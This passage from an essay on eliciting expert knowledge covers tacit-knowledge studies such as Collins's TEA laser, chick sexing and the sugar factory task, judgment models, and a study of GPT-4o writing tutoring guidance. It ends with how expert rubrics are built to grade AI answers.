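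The groups also had different instructors. The instructor who taught from the list was one of the six surgeons interviewed to create it, while the other had never seen the materials. Campbell and colleagues matched the instructors for experience and teaching ratings, but spending hours analysing an operation could make someone a better teacher of it whatever slides they use. The groups' scores on a written knowledge test did not differ significantly, but this result is hard to interpret because the paper gives a maximum score of 17 for one version of the test and reports an average of 18.17 on a supposedly equivalent version.

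Other trials changed the medium along with the content. In one that Edwards and colleagues describe, trainees given the elicited material used an interactive website, while the comparison group read a technical manual. Edwards and colleagues point out that in another trial, a study day and a multimedia program worked equally well when both used elicited content. That is some evidence that the choice between a website and a study day matters little, but it doesn't show that a manual would have worked as well. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, say that earlier research in general had the same weakness, because it did not separate the source of the content from decisions about how to teach it.

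Two trials that included only medical students found no benefit in technique. Edwards and colleagues suggest that students need some surgical experience before they can use advice about difficult decisions. This is plausible, but neither trial reported how its training material had been elicited. One used a commercial app whose published studies gave no details of the process, so the students may have received material similar to an ordinary textbook.

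There are also few results from real operations. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* reports that in a trial of hip replacement, the training led to faster procedures, fewer errors and more accurate placement of the artificial socket, but the trainees were not operating on patients. Of the 12 studies that Edwards and colleagues reviewed, only one reported outcomes for patients. In that study, trainees learned to insert a catheter into a large vein. The group whose course used cognitive task analysis had no complications and the other group had two, so few that the difference could easily be due to chance.

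Courses built this way therefore probably teach better than the usual ones, but it is much less certain that the elicited knowledge is the reason. A fairer trial would give two groups the same instructor, exercises and amount of practice. One group's course would be written from a surgeon's unaided description and the other's from the merged interviews. Examiners would judge the operation by its result, such as whether the tube was in the airway and how long it took, so that neither group could benefit from memorising the checklist.

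## Expert judgment that resists being put into words

When every expert leaves out the same item, interviews alone cannot show whether a better question would elicit it or whether no question could. Some philosophers and sociologists hold that every real skill has a part that no question can elicit. Many psychologists reply that experts must be responding to something, and that a patient analyst can find out what it is. An analyst who accepts the first view will stop interviewing sooner and send the trainee to work beside the expert.

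### Learning to build a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric current tends to jump through the gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. The new design prevented this by sending very short pulses of current across the laser rather than along it. The laser was fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could make a simple version in a few days.

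Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached seven British laboratories. He interviewed scientists at all seven and at the five North American laboratories that had passed the skill on. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. On two occasions people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and they failed.

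Even a visit was often not enough, because the builders themselves didn't know which features mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. But a third had filed them roughly to shape, a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

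In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained that the laser's circuit diagram didn't show how close the capacitor had to be to the top electrode. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the lead from there to the electrode is too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor near the electrode.

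The case for written instructions is better than these failures suggest, because the scientists were also rivals. One told Collins that a published article always proves you have built the device but never enables anyone else to build it. Another said he told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it but telephoned the authors first to check the measurements, and Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed. He also accepted that a laboratory might be able to build the device from published sources alone. His study shows that the documents these scientists wrote were inadequate, not that any document would be.

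The same pattern has appeared where people had more time. Russian physicists made measurements on sapphire crystals about 20 years before anyone in the West could repeat them, and Collins (2001) attributed at least part of the delay to missing know-how.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps it out of words.

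*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that it matters or that the listener lacks it. The capacitor lead is an example, since one sentence is enough to explain it. Commoncog, a website about business expertise, points out that all such knowledge can in principle be put into words, though researchers often need weeks or months to do it. Interviews work best on this kind of tacit knowledge.

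*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on how the body and brain work. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing a bicycle, but no rider can calculate fast enough to use it. Collins imagines riding in gravity so weak that the bicycle topples very slowly, which would give the rider time to apply the formula. An analyst may therefore be able to describe a somatic skill by measuring what the expert does, but a trainee will still have to practise.

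*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. To ride through a city, a cyclist needs not only balance but also a sense of whether a driver's wave means "go ahead" and how close is too close. These conventions differ between cities and change over time. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book on the subject, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society, with individuals drawing on it. An analyst can write down today's conventions, but the list will go out of date and will not cover every new situation.

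Collins had already made the best argument for this limit in the laser paper, using the letter *x* in algebra. Its meaning doesn't depend on whether it is chalked or printed, or on which day it is written. But it can stand for different numbers in different equations, and a capital *X* sometimes means something else. Each rule added to a list like this would cover more past uses of *x*, but the list would still not determine how to interpret the next use. If this is right, all instructions depend on a reader who already knows how to apply them.

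That rules out a complete account of any skill, but most readers don't need one. A trainee firefighter told to cool the tanks before using foam already knows what tanks, foam and cooling are. A program like MYCIN starts without that background, so its builders have to spell out far more.

The boundaries between these kinds of knowledge are not firm. As an example of collective knowledge, Taber gives the craft knowledge that passes between laboratories only when staff move, yet the capacitor lead proved easy to describe. Lynch argues in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that the ambiguity of such cases is a reason to look harder at relational knowledge, which Collins considers less interesting theoretically. Analysts have a practical reason to agree with Lynch, because relational knowledge is the kind most worth asking about.

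### Experts who no longer follow rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, criticized expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986), which describes five stages of learning a skill. A novice driver follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a fixed speed. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, having learned from examples what straining sounds like. A competent driver chooses a goal and plans how to reach it. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is entering a bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do. An expert lifts their foot off the accelerator without deliberating.

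Knowledge engineers assumed that experts still used the rules they had once learned, but unconsciously, in "compiled" form. The Dreyfus brothers thought that experts had left the rules behind, as a child leaves stabilisers behind after learning to ride a bicycle. On their account, experts respond to a whole situation because it resembles earlier ones, and which details matter depends on the rest of the situation. They argued that an expert pressed for rules falls back on the ones beginners use, so a program built from those rules might become competent but would never match the expert.

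They supported this with a demonstration in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers read to him at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong play does not require deliberate calculation, at least for one player in very fast games. But Kaplan could have been recognising separate features of the position without thinking about them.

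In their cognitive psychology paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this view, a cue brings back something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. If a nurse can tell sick babies from healthy ones better than chance, she must perceive some difference between them. Someone could in principle describe that difference, even if she can't.

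The neonatal nurses are the best example of evidence that is hard to reconcile with the Dreyfus argument. Some of the signs of infection they named under questioning were the opposite of those in adults, so they can hardly have been reciting what they had learned as beginners. Kahneman and Klein report that Crandall and a colleague later confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a course for new staff. MYCIN is also hard to reconcile with the argument because it prescribed about as well as specialists, although it relied on other people to notice the relevant details.

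Both sides agree that experts mostly recognise situations instead of reasoning from rules, but they disagree about whether a list of cues can replace that recognition. By one estimate a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, too many for any series of interviews to collect. A sign may also matter only in combination with others, as the nurses' signs often did. The psychologists are probably right that the cues exist, but finding some of them is far from enough to reproduce the skill.

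### Running a sugar factory

In a well-known laboratory task, people seem to acquire a skill that they cannot describe. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people manage an imaginary sugar factory on a computer, with the goal of bringing output to a target and keeping it there. On each turn they chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory made.

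Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind the factory, which the players never saw:

> new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Here workers are in hundreds and output is in thousands of tons, and both run from 1 to 12. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons and the factory has just made 5,000. Hiring 700 workers gives 2 × 7 − 5 = 9, which is on target. But keeping 700 workers next time gives 2 × 7 − 9 = 5, and output drops back to 5,000. The program also moved the result up or down by 1,000 tons on about two turns in three, which made the pattern harder to spot.

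In the 1984 experiments, practice made people significantly better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Explaining the system to them improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk while they worked. When asked how they had controlled the system, some protested that they could not put it into words, and others wrote only that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the sugar level.

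Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, describe a stricter test by Stanley and colleagues. Every ten turns, players wrote instructions for running the factory, and other people tried to follow them. The instructions helped only when written about 40 turns after the writer's own performance had improved. The players could evidently use what they had learned well before they could explain it to others, but with more experience they could explain some of it.

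Buchner and his colleagues suspected that the written questions were unfair to good players. Someone who holds output near 9,000 tons keeps meeting the same few situations and never finds out what happens at 2,000. The researchers repeated the experiment with 38 students, who were on target for an average of 7.6 of the first 30 turns and 9.1 of the next 30. In each set of 30, a student met only about 20 of the 144 possible combinations of workforce and previous output. The students answered about 5 of 12 questions correctly, compared with at most about 3 for blind guessing. Those who had met more combinations answered more questions correctly but had spent fewer turns on target.

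In a 1989 study by Marescaux and colleagues, players did better on questions about situations from their own session than on questions about made-up ones. When shown a situation they had previously handled correctly, they gave the same response 57% of the time. Dienes and Berry conclude that people at first learn this task by remembering what worked in particular situations. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (Marescaux, 1997) finds little evidence overall for the sharp separation that the early experiments suggested.

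If that is right, an interviewer who asks these players how the factory works is asking for a rule they never had. It would be more useful to ask, "You've got 700 workers and output has just fallen to 5,000. What now?" Interviewers who use the incident method similarly ask about one fire instead of fires in general. But the players were still beginners after a few dozen turns with an artificial system, so we can't tell from these experiments how someone with 20 years' experience stores what they know.

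### Telling male chicks from female ones

Egg producers want to remove male chicks within hours of hatching, when the sexes look almost identical. Professional chick sexers gently squeeze each bird to expose a bump the size of a pinhead, look at it for about half a second, and sort up to 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that the sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. The job had a reputation for taking years to learn, and it seems a clear example of knowledge that can't be put into words.

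Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years. They gave him 18 photographs of chicks' genitals and asked him to circle the part that mattered. Comparing the photographs, they saw that the circled part usually bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed with their sketch of the difference.

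They then wrote a single page of instructions. It explained where to find the bump and said that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. People with no experience sorted the 18 photographs, read the page for about a minute, and sorted them again:

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
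| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professionals, averaging 24 years in the job | 72% | not applicable |

The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the professionals relied on much the same cue.

The skill proved teachable because so much of it depended on one cue in one place, and beginners had not known where to look. A bulge is recognizable from almost any angle, and everyday words are enough to distinguish it from a hollow. A difference of degree, such as a slightly longer or more curved bump, would have been much harder to convey. A few professionals already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert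 checked the results. In Collins's terms, this part of the skill was relational, although the page used drawings as well as words.

A minute's reading is not enough to make someone a chick sexer. The photographs came from a set chosen to show rare and difficult types, and the professionals never got the most common types wrong. With a live bird, they could also vary the pressure and watch the bump change shape. If the 18 types had appeared as often as they do in real flocks, the instructed novices would have scored about 90%. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. The professionals said they had reached 95% in two or three months, then spent years learning the rare types. The page also did not cover the somatic skill of holding and squeezing a chick without hurting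 it.

### The baker and the bread machine

Nonaka and Takeuchi's best-known example of turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge also involves a manual skill. In the 1980s the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine that could not knead dough properly. In their 1995 account, a software developer named Ikuko Tanaka trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch". After much trial and error, they added ribs inside the machine, and the bread improved.

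The story is weak evidence for elicitation because the baker explained nothing. Tanaka learned by working with him and then put what she had learned into words herself. In a critique of Nonaka's theory, Gourlay notes that Nonaka uses the bread machine to illustrate how one person picks up another's tacit knowledge without it becoming explicit.

In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested the further claim that the baker's knowledge had gone into the machine and its manual. They made bread with and without a machine and compared what people did. They argued that the machine imitates only a few of the baker's actions and that people supply the rest. Someone still has to choose the flour, measure the ingredients and judge the loaf. A baker waits if the dough rises slowly on a cold morning, but a simple machine starts baking when the timer runs out.

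The criticism is convincing if converting knowledge means giving the machine the baker's skill, but an engineer may need much less than that. Although "twisting stretch" described the skill poorly, it was good enough to suggest the machine's ribs.

### Experts who are fluent and wrong

An analyst can also meet experts who say a great deal but know less than they think. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

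Klein had spent his career studying skilled intuition and Kahneman had spent his studying mistaken intuition, so they expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper. They agreed on two conditions that must hold before anyone should trust an expert's intuition:

- The situation has to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
- The expert has to have had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

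Fires and sick babies meet the first condition fairly well because buildings and bodies usually show some warning signs, but share prices and long-range political forecasts do not. If public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. The cues do not need to be perfect. A skilled poker player loses plenty of hands but makes better bets than a beginner.

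Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them. An interviewer would have described him as an expert with an excellent record.

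Confidence does not help to tell good intuitions from bad ones, because it depends largely on how consistent the expert's information is. Weak evidence that all points the same way can make someone very sure. Skill in one task also does not guarantee skill in another, even within the same job. Auditors may judge accounts well but be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but develops only under particular conditions.

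None of the interview methods checks these conditions, and researchers usually choose experts whom colleagues recommend. Kahneman and Klein think that colleagues can identify the best people in a field, but even the best may do worse than a simple statistical formula. A stockbroker might describe cues as vividly as a fire officer does, and the analyst could turn them into an equally convincing table. It is therefore worth asking before the interview how the expert learns that a decision was wrong, and how long that usually takes.

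## Inferring expertise from decisions instead of asking

A judgment model is a statistical formula or set of rules that describes how an expert decides. To build one, an analyst collects the expert's past decisions, along with the information the expert had each time, and looks for a formula or rules that reproduce those decisions. The expert doesn't have to explain anything, so the method suits people who can make a judgment but can't explain how they made it.

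### Fitting a formula to an expert's judgments

The simplest judgment model adds up the cues, giving each its own weight:

> judgment = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + error

Each *x* is a cue expressed as a number, and its weight *b* is how far the judgment rises when that cue rises by one point. The constant *b*₀ is the predicted judgment when every cue is zero, and the error is the part of the actual judgment that the formula doesn't reproduce. Linear regression, the standard way to fit the formula, finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

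Suppose a dealer scores used pianos out of 100 as purchases for a learner, after an assistant has rated each one's tone and cabinet out of 10. These are four invented pianos:

| Piano | Tone | Cabinet | Dealer's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 41 | 40 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 55 | 56 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 59 | 60 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 77 | 76 |

With the cabinet unchanged, four extra points for tone raise the dealer's score by 14 from A to B and by 18 from C to D. The average is 16, or 4 per point of tone. The same calculation gives 5 per point for the cabinet, so the fitted formula is 4 + 4 × tone + 5 × cabinet. Yet the dealer says that tone counts three times as much as the cabinet.

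The analyst could ask the dealer why piano C scored higher than B, although C sounds worse. Perhaps a battered cabinet makes the dealer suspect years in a damp room, which can damage a piano in ways that a short trial doesn't reveal. The formula shows that the cabinet matters but doesn't include that reason.

Fitted weights can also mislead. In a real shop, well-kept pianos tend to have both good tone and good cabinets, so regression can't reliably show which of the two the dealer was responding to.

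Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed studies that compared the weights people said they gave to cues with weights fitted to their decisions. People tended to overestimate the importance they gave to minor cues and underestimate how much they relied on a few major ones. However, Reilly and Doherty later found that many students could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's, so part of the problem may be that people find it hard to express a weight as a number.

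*Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995) cites two studies of which cues experts use. In one, court judges used only a few of the available facts when sentencing. In the other, soil experts referred to properties irrelevant to the classification they were making. Bolger suggests that the soil experts may have been ruling out other possibilities or following a habit from other tasks. An analyst would have to ask them which it was.

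### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a judgment model could replace the person it came from. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked how well the ratings and the formulas agreed with them:

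| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best model of a psychologist | 0.43 |

Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to only about 86 patients and tested them on the rest, the model was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons. The gains were small, however, and no psychologist or model was very accurate.

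Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, while a formula always gives the same answer. The mathematics shows how much this matters. Let *G* be the correlation between the psychologist's fitted formula and the best possible linear formula for the diagnoses. Let *R*ₑ be how well that best formula predicts the diagnoses, and *R*ₛ how closely the psychologist's ratings follow their own fitted formula. Then:

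> accuracy of the model = *G* × *R*ₑ
>
> accuracy of the psychologist = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *N*

Here *N* is the contribution of any sound judgment that a linear formula can't capture, such as recognising a meaningful pattern of scores. Goldberg's average figures were 0.68 for *G*, 0.46 for *R*ₑ and 0.77 for *R*ₛ, and *N* works out at about 0.05. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's is 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.05, or about 0.29, close to the observed 0.28. Replacing the psychologist with the model adds about 0.07 to accuracy through consistency but subtracts about 0.05 through the loss of sound judgment.

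The averaged ratings support this explanation. Averaging cancels out much of each person's inconsistency, so a model of the average had little left to remove, and it did slightly worse than the average itself.

Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's, had a less flattering explanation for the models' success. His paper *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) suggested that almost any linear formula would do well if each weight had the right sign. In the piano example, giving tone and cabinet a weight of 4.5 each changes no score by more than 2 points. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) discusses a case in which equal weights helped to decide which bullet the Denver police should use. If Dawes is right, the expert mainly contributes knowledge of which cues matter and whether each counts for or against. A model's accuracy is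 then little evidence that its exact weights capture the expert's skill.

Goldberg's result is also weak evidence about experts in other fields. Bolger notes that models often beat experts only narrowly, perhaps because nobody could do much better on the tasks researchers chose. A review of more than fifty comparisons found that training improved clinical psychologists' accuracy but years of practice added almost nothing. These psychologists may never have had the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. A fire officer, who soon sees whether the water is working, would be harder for a model to beat.

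### What a linear model leaves out

A linear model can use only the cues that somebody has recorded. If a piano has a cracked iron frame, the dealer will reject it, but the formula will still give it 76 points for good tone and a handsome cabinet. Psychologists call such a fact a broken-leg cue, after Paul Meehl's example of a person whose habits are a good guide to where they will go this evening until you learn that they have broken a leg. Broken-leg cues are too rare to be detected by regression on past cases, but people notice them easily, and Bolger cites some evidence that this helps loan officers compete with statistical models.

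The linear form also assumes that each cue has the same effect whatever the others are. This would not hold for the neonatal nurses' signs, which often mattered only in combination. An analyst can add a term for a combination, such as *b*₃*x*₁*x*₂, but needs many more cases to estimate its weight.

A model of an expert's judgments often loses little accuracy when it leaves out combinations of cues. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961) in which people learned a task whose correct answers depended on combinations of size, shape and colour. One person's judgments correlated 0.84 with the correct answers, while a linear model of those judgments, which ignored combinations, correlated 0.89. Experts can also be wrong about combinations, especially when they generalise from a few memorable cases.

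Finally, the formula doesn't show what the expert looked at first or when they stopped looking. A trainee who learned only the formula would know how to score a piano but not how to judge its tone.

### Learning rules for soybean diseases

If-then rules can represent combinations, and a program can learn them from an expert's decisions. Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared such rules with rules obtained from an expert in a study of soybean diseases, *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*. The program learned from a few hundred diagnosed plants, and the researchers tested both sets of rules on others. The learned rules ranked the right disease first in about 98% of test cases, compared with about 72% for the expert's rules.

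The program relied on expert help. People had chosen which plant features to record, and the program also used background knowledge that experts had supplied. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks for studying decisions instead of asking about them.

Some of what the expert meant may have been lost when the rules were programmed. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983) describe how a later version of the program scored the rules. They write that a plant probably doesn't have downy mildew if any of the important signs is missing, and one of those signs is mildew on the underside of the leaves. But the program averaged the important signs, so a plant with mildew on the upper surface instead still scored 0.79 for downy mildew, well above the 0.65 needed to suggest a disease. A poor result could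 therefore come from the scoring method rather than from what the expert said.

At least one of the expert's rules may have contained a mistake. Marion Edwards examined the rules in a 1991 note that Bloedorn (1992) passed on under the heading *Soybean data explanation*. One rule required below-normal rainfall for a type of root rot, but all ten cases of it in the public data had above-normal rainfall. A program that learns from the data would be unlikely to make that error. If the expert's rules were a first attempt, correcting them on the training cases, as in ripple-down rules, might have closed much of the gap. Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the expert's rules, but the public data differed from the original, so this is not evidence that those results were wrong.

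*PLANT/ds Revisited* (Uhrik, 1982) reports that both sets of rules also had trouble with missing information. A high score on complete records therefore doesn't show how well either set would work for a farmer who had not checked everything.

Even a very accurate learned rule may differ from the one the expert uses. In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Bloomfield gave a commercial program ten points on a graph, each labelled by whether it lay on the line *y* = *x*. A person would soon see that points on the line have equal coordinates. The program instead divided the graph into rectangles, which sorted the ten points correctly but could misclassify a new one. Bloomfield adds that experts who can't say everything they know may also fail to choose the right features or a good range of examples.

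### Guidance written by a language model

A language model can read experts' work and describe it in ordinary sentences, which a trainee can use more easily than a table of weights. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a description is more useful than what experts say in interviews.

Their material came from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 700 excerpts from online mathematics tutoring. In each, a child in first to fifth grade made a mistake and a novice tutor replied. Experienced teachers then wrote better replies. In one excerpt, a child said that 15 − 6 is 11, and the novice answered, "That was a good effort." The teacher suggested counting down six numbers from 15 and did so, ending at 9.

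Wang and colleagues also used cognitive task analysis to find out how teachers decide what to say. Over several months, two teachers revised novices' replies and discussed them in weekly meetings. The researchers asked what the teachers had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. This produced a framework with three steps, which two more teachers then tried out:

1. Infer the type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip.
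2. Choose a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.
3. Identify the intention behind it, such as motivating the student or diagnosing the mistake.

Each step comes with a list of options to choose from.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the excerpts to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and prompted it to extract the teachers' thinking from the novices' and teachers' replies. It typically produced a list of about eight steps. One version starts with identifying the mistake and acknowledging the student's effort, moves on to explanations, questions and examples, and ends with encouragement. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote two other kinds of guidance, one without seeing any excerpts and one based on the excerpts but limited to three steps.

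In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to reply to 122 mistakes from excerpts it had not seen before. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, between 85 and 99 in each group, wrote replies to five mistakes each. Every group saw three examples of teachers' replies, and all but one also received guidance. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first study also for how human they sounded:

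| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the teachers' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Three-step framework from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without excerpts | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with excerpts, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, with excerpts, no limit on steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guidance based on excerpts beat the interview framework by 0.246 points in the first study and 0.517 in the second. Both differences were statistically significant. In the second study, the novices who used this guidance scored about as well as the teachers.

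### Does the guidance explain the experts?

The advantage of GPT-4o's guidance over the framework was mostly in the scores for caring. Novices who used the guidance scored 0.818 points higher for caring than those who used the framework, but the difference in usefulness was not significant. The first study showed a similar pattern, although the gain in usefulness was closer to significance.

Much of this may be due to the second step of GPT-4o's guidance, which told novices to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. About 60% of their replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the framework, encouraging the student was just one option in a long list. Praising effort is hardly a hidden skill, since the novice tutors in the original excerpts were already doing it, though GPT-4o may have picked up a habit so routine that the teachers didn't think to mention it. Wang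 and colleagues found such phrases typical of the weaker replies by GPT-4, an earlier model, which praised the attempt without addressing how the student had reached the answer.

The scoring is a bigger problem. GPT-4o rated the teachers' own replies 0.675 points below those it wrote with its best guidance, and only about 0.04 above those it wrote with no guidance. Human raters had rated similar replies differently when Wang and colleagues asked teachers to compare them with the original tutor's, on a scale from −2 to 2. The expert teachers' replies averaged 1.02, compared with 0.84 for the best version of GPT-4 and 0.51 for GPT-4 without the framework.

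The two results cannot be compared directly because the models and scales differed. Cho and colleagues had also changed the definition of usefulness to favour replies that guide students to correct themselves over those that give the answer. That may be good teaching, but the teacher who counted down from 15 to 9 would lose points under this definition. A scale that penalises experts for what they actually do is a poor measure of whether guidance has captured their expertise.

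Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against those of eight tutors, who rated 40 replies. The tutors' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 for the overall score, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. This shows that GPT-4o's scores broadly separate good replies from bad ones, but not that people would see a difference of a quarter of a point between two sets of guidance. The 40 replies came from seven sources, or about six each, too few to compare the sources directly. Grok, a model from another company, gave similar results when it rescored the replies, so the findings don't depend on GPT-4o alone. But language models may all favor qualities that teachers don't.

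Two of the other checks cast doubt on how much GPT-4o learned from the teachers. In one, GPT-4o used general tips from a college's website on how to correct students in any subject. Its replies were significantly less useful but more caring than those based on its own guidance, and scored as well overall. When GPT-4o could search a larger set of 420 excerpts while writing its guidance, that guidance scored higher overall than the tips. So the excerpts probably added something about teaching mathematics, but a web page of general advice would apparently also have scored higher than the interview framework.

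In the other check, Cho and colleagues repeated the whole first study with two later models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guidance based on the excerpts again beat the teachers' framework, but it was not significantly better than guidance the same models wrote without seeing the excerpts. These models may already have learned enough about good teaching in training. An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, did better with the framework than with any guidance it wrote itself.

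The framework is also a poor measure of everything experts can explain. Wang and colleagues designed it for deciding about a particular mistake, and it worked well for that, raising GPT-4's average rating from 0.51 to 0.84. Nobody had asked the teachers to write advice for beginners. The format evidently matters, because GPT-4o's own guidance, when limited to three steps, did no better with novices than the framework. A fairer comparison would be a page of advice of similar length, written by an analyst who had interviewed the teachers for that purpose.

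The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in its title. Reading experts' replies helped GPT-4o write guidance that was easy for novices to follow and raised their scores, and this took little of the experts' time. The study doesn't establish whether the guidance describes how experts think, but Wang and colleagues' data could be used to test this directly. The teachers recorded the error, strategy and intention they chose for each mistake. If GPT-4o's guidance describes their thinking, people who read it should be better at predicting those choices for excerpts that GPT-4o has not seen.

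## Elicited expertise in training and evaluating AI systems

Cho and colleagues had to define a useful tutor's reply before they could score one, and their definition lowered expert teachers' scores. AI developers also have to define a good answer when no automatic check exists. A computer can test a program by running it, or compare a sum with the right answer, but it can't check medical advice that way. Developers therefore ask physicians what good advice contains and turn their answers into a rubric, a written list of grading criteria.

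A language model learns from text that *E. coli* is a bacterium, so developers don't need to interview a physician to teach it that. They still need experts to explain what separates good work from bad, which experts may find as hard to put into words as their rules for diagnosis. A missing rule in MYCIN led to a wrong answer that a physician could notice, whereas a missing criterion in a rubric lets a poor answer get a high score, and training on that score makes such answers more common.

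### From an expert's criteria to a score

Experts usually start with a specific request, such as a parent's question about a sick baby. They list what a good answer should contain and what it must avoid, and give each criterion a weight, using negative weights for faults.

A grader should be able to answer yes or no to each criterion in a rubric. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes instructions for a model that drafts medical rubrics, which would suit a human author equally well. A criterion about a kidney test should give the correct value, 0.9 mg/dL, instead of requiring only that the answer mention the result. For a decision that affects safety, at least one criterion should check that the answer contains no dangerous recommendation.

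Other experts then look for mistakes and omissions. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of 100 tasks based on patient records, a panel of 11 physicians checked whether the grading criteria were appropriate and complete, and approved or rejected each proposed change.

To test agreement, two people grade the same answers separately. If they often disagree about a criterion, its wording may be vague, or they may have different standards. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If a set of answers meets 80% of the criteria, a grader who passes everything will match a perfect grader 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often use macro-F1, which averages one score for identifying the criteria an answer meets and another for identifying those it doesn't. The grader who passes everything gets a macro-F1 of 0.44 out of 1.

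Finally, a person or a language model marks each criterion for a new answer. The usual score is:

> score = (points for criteria met − penalties for faults) / total points available

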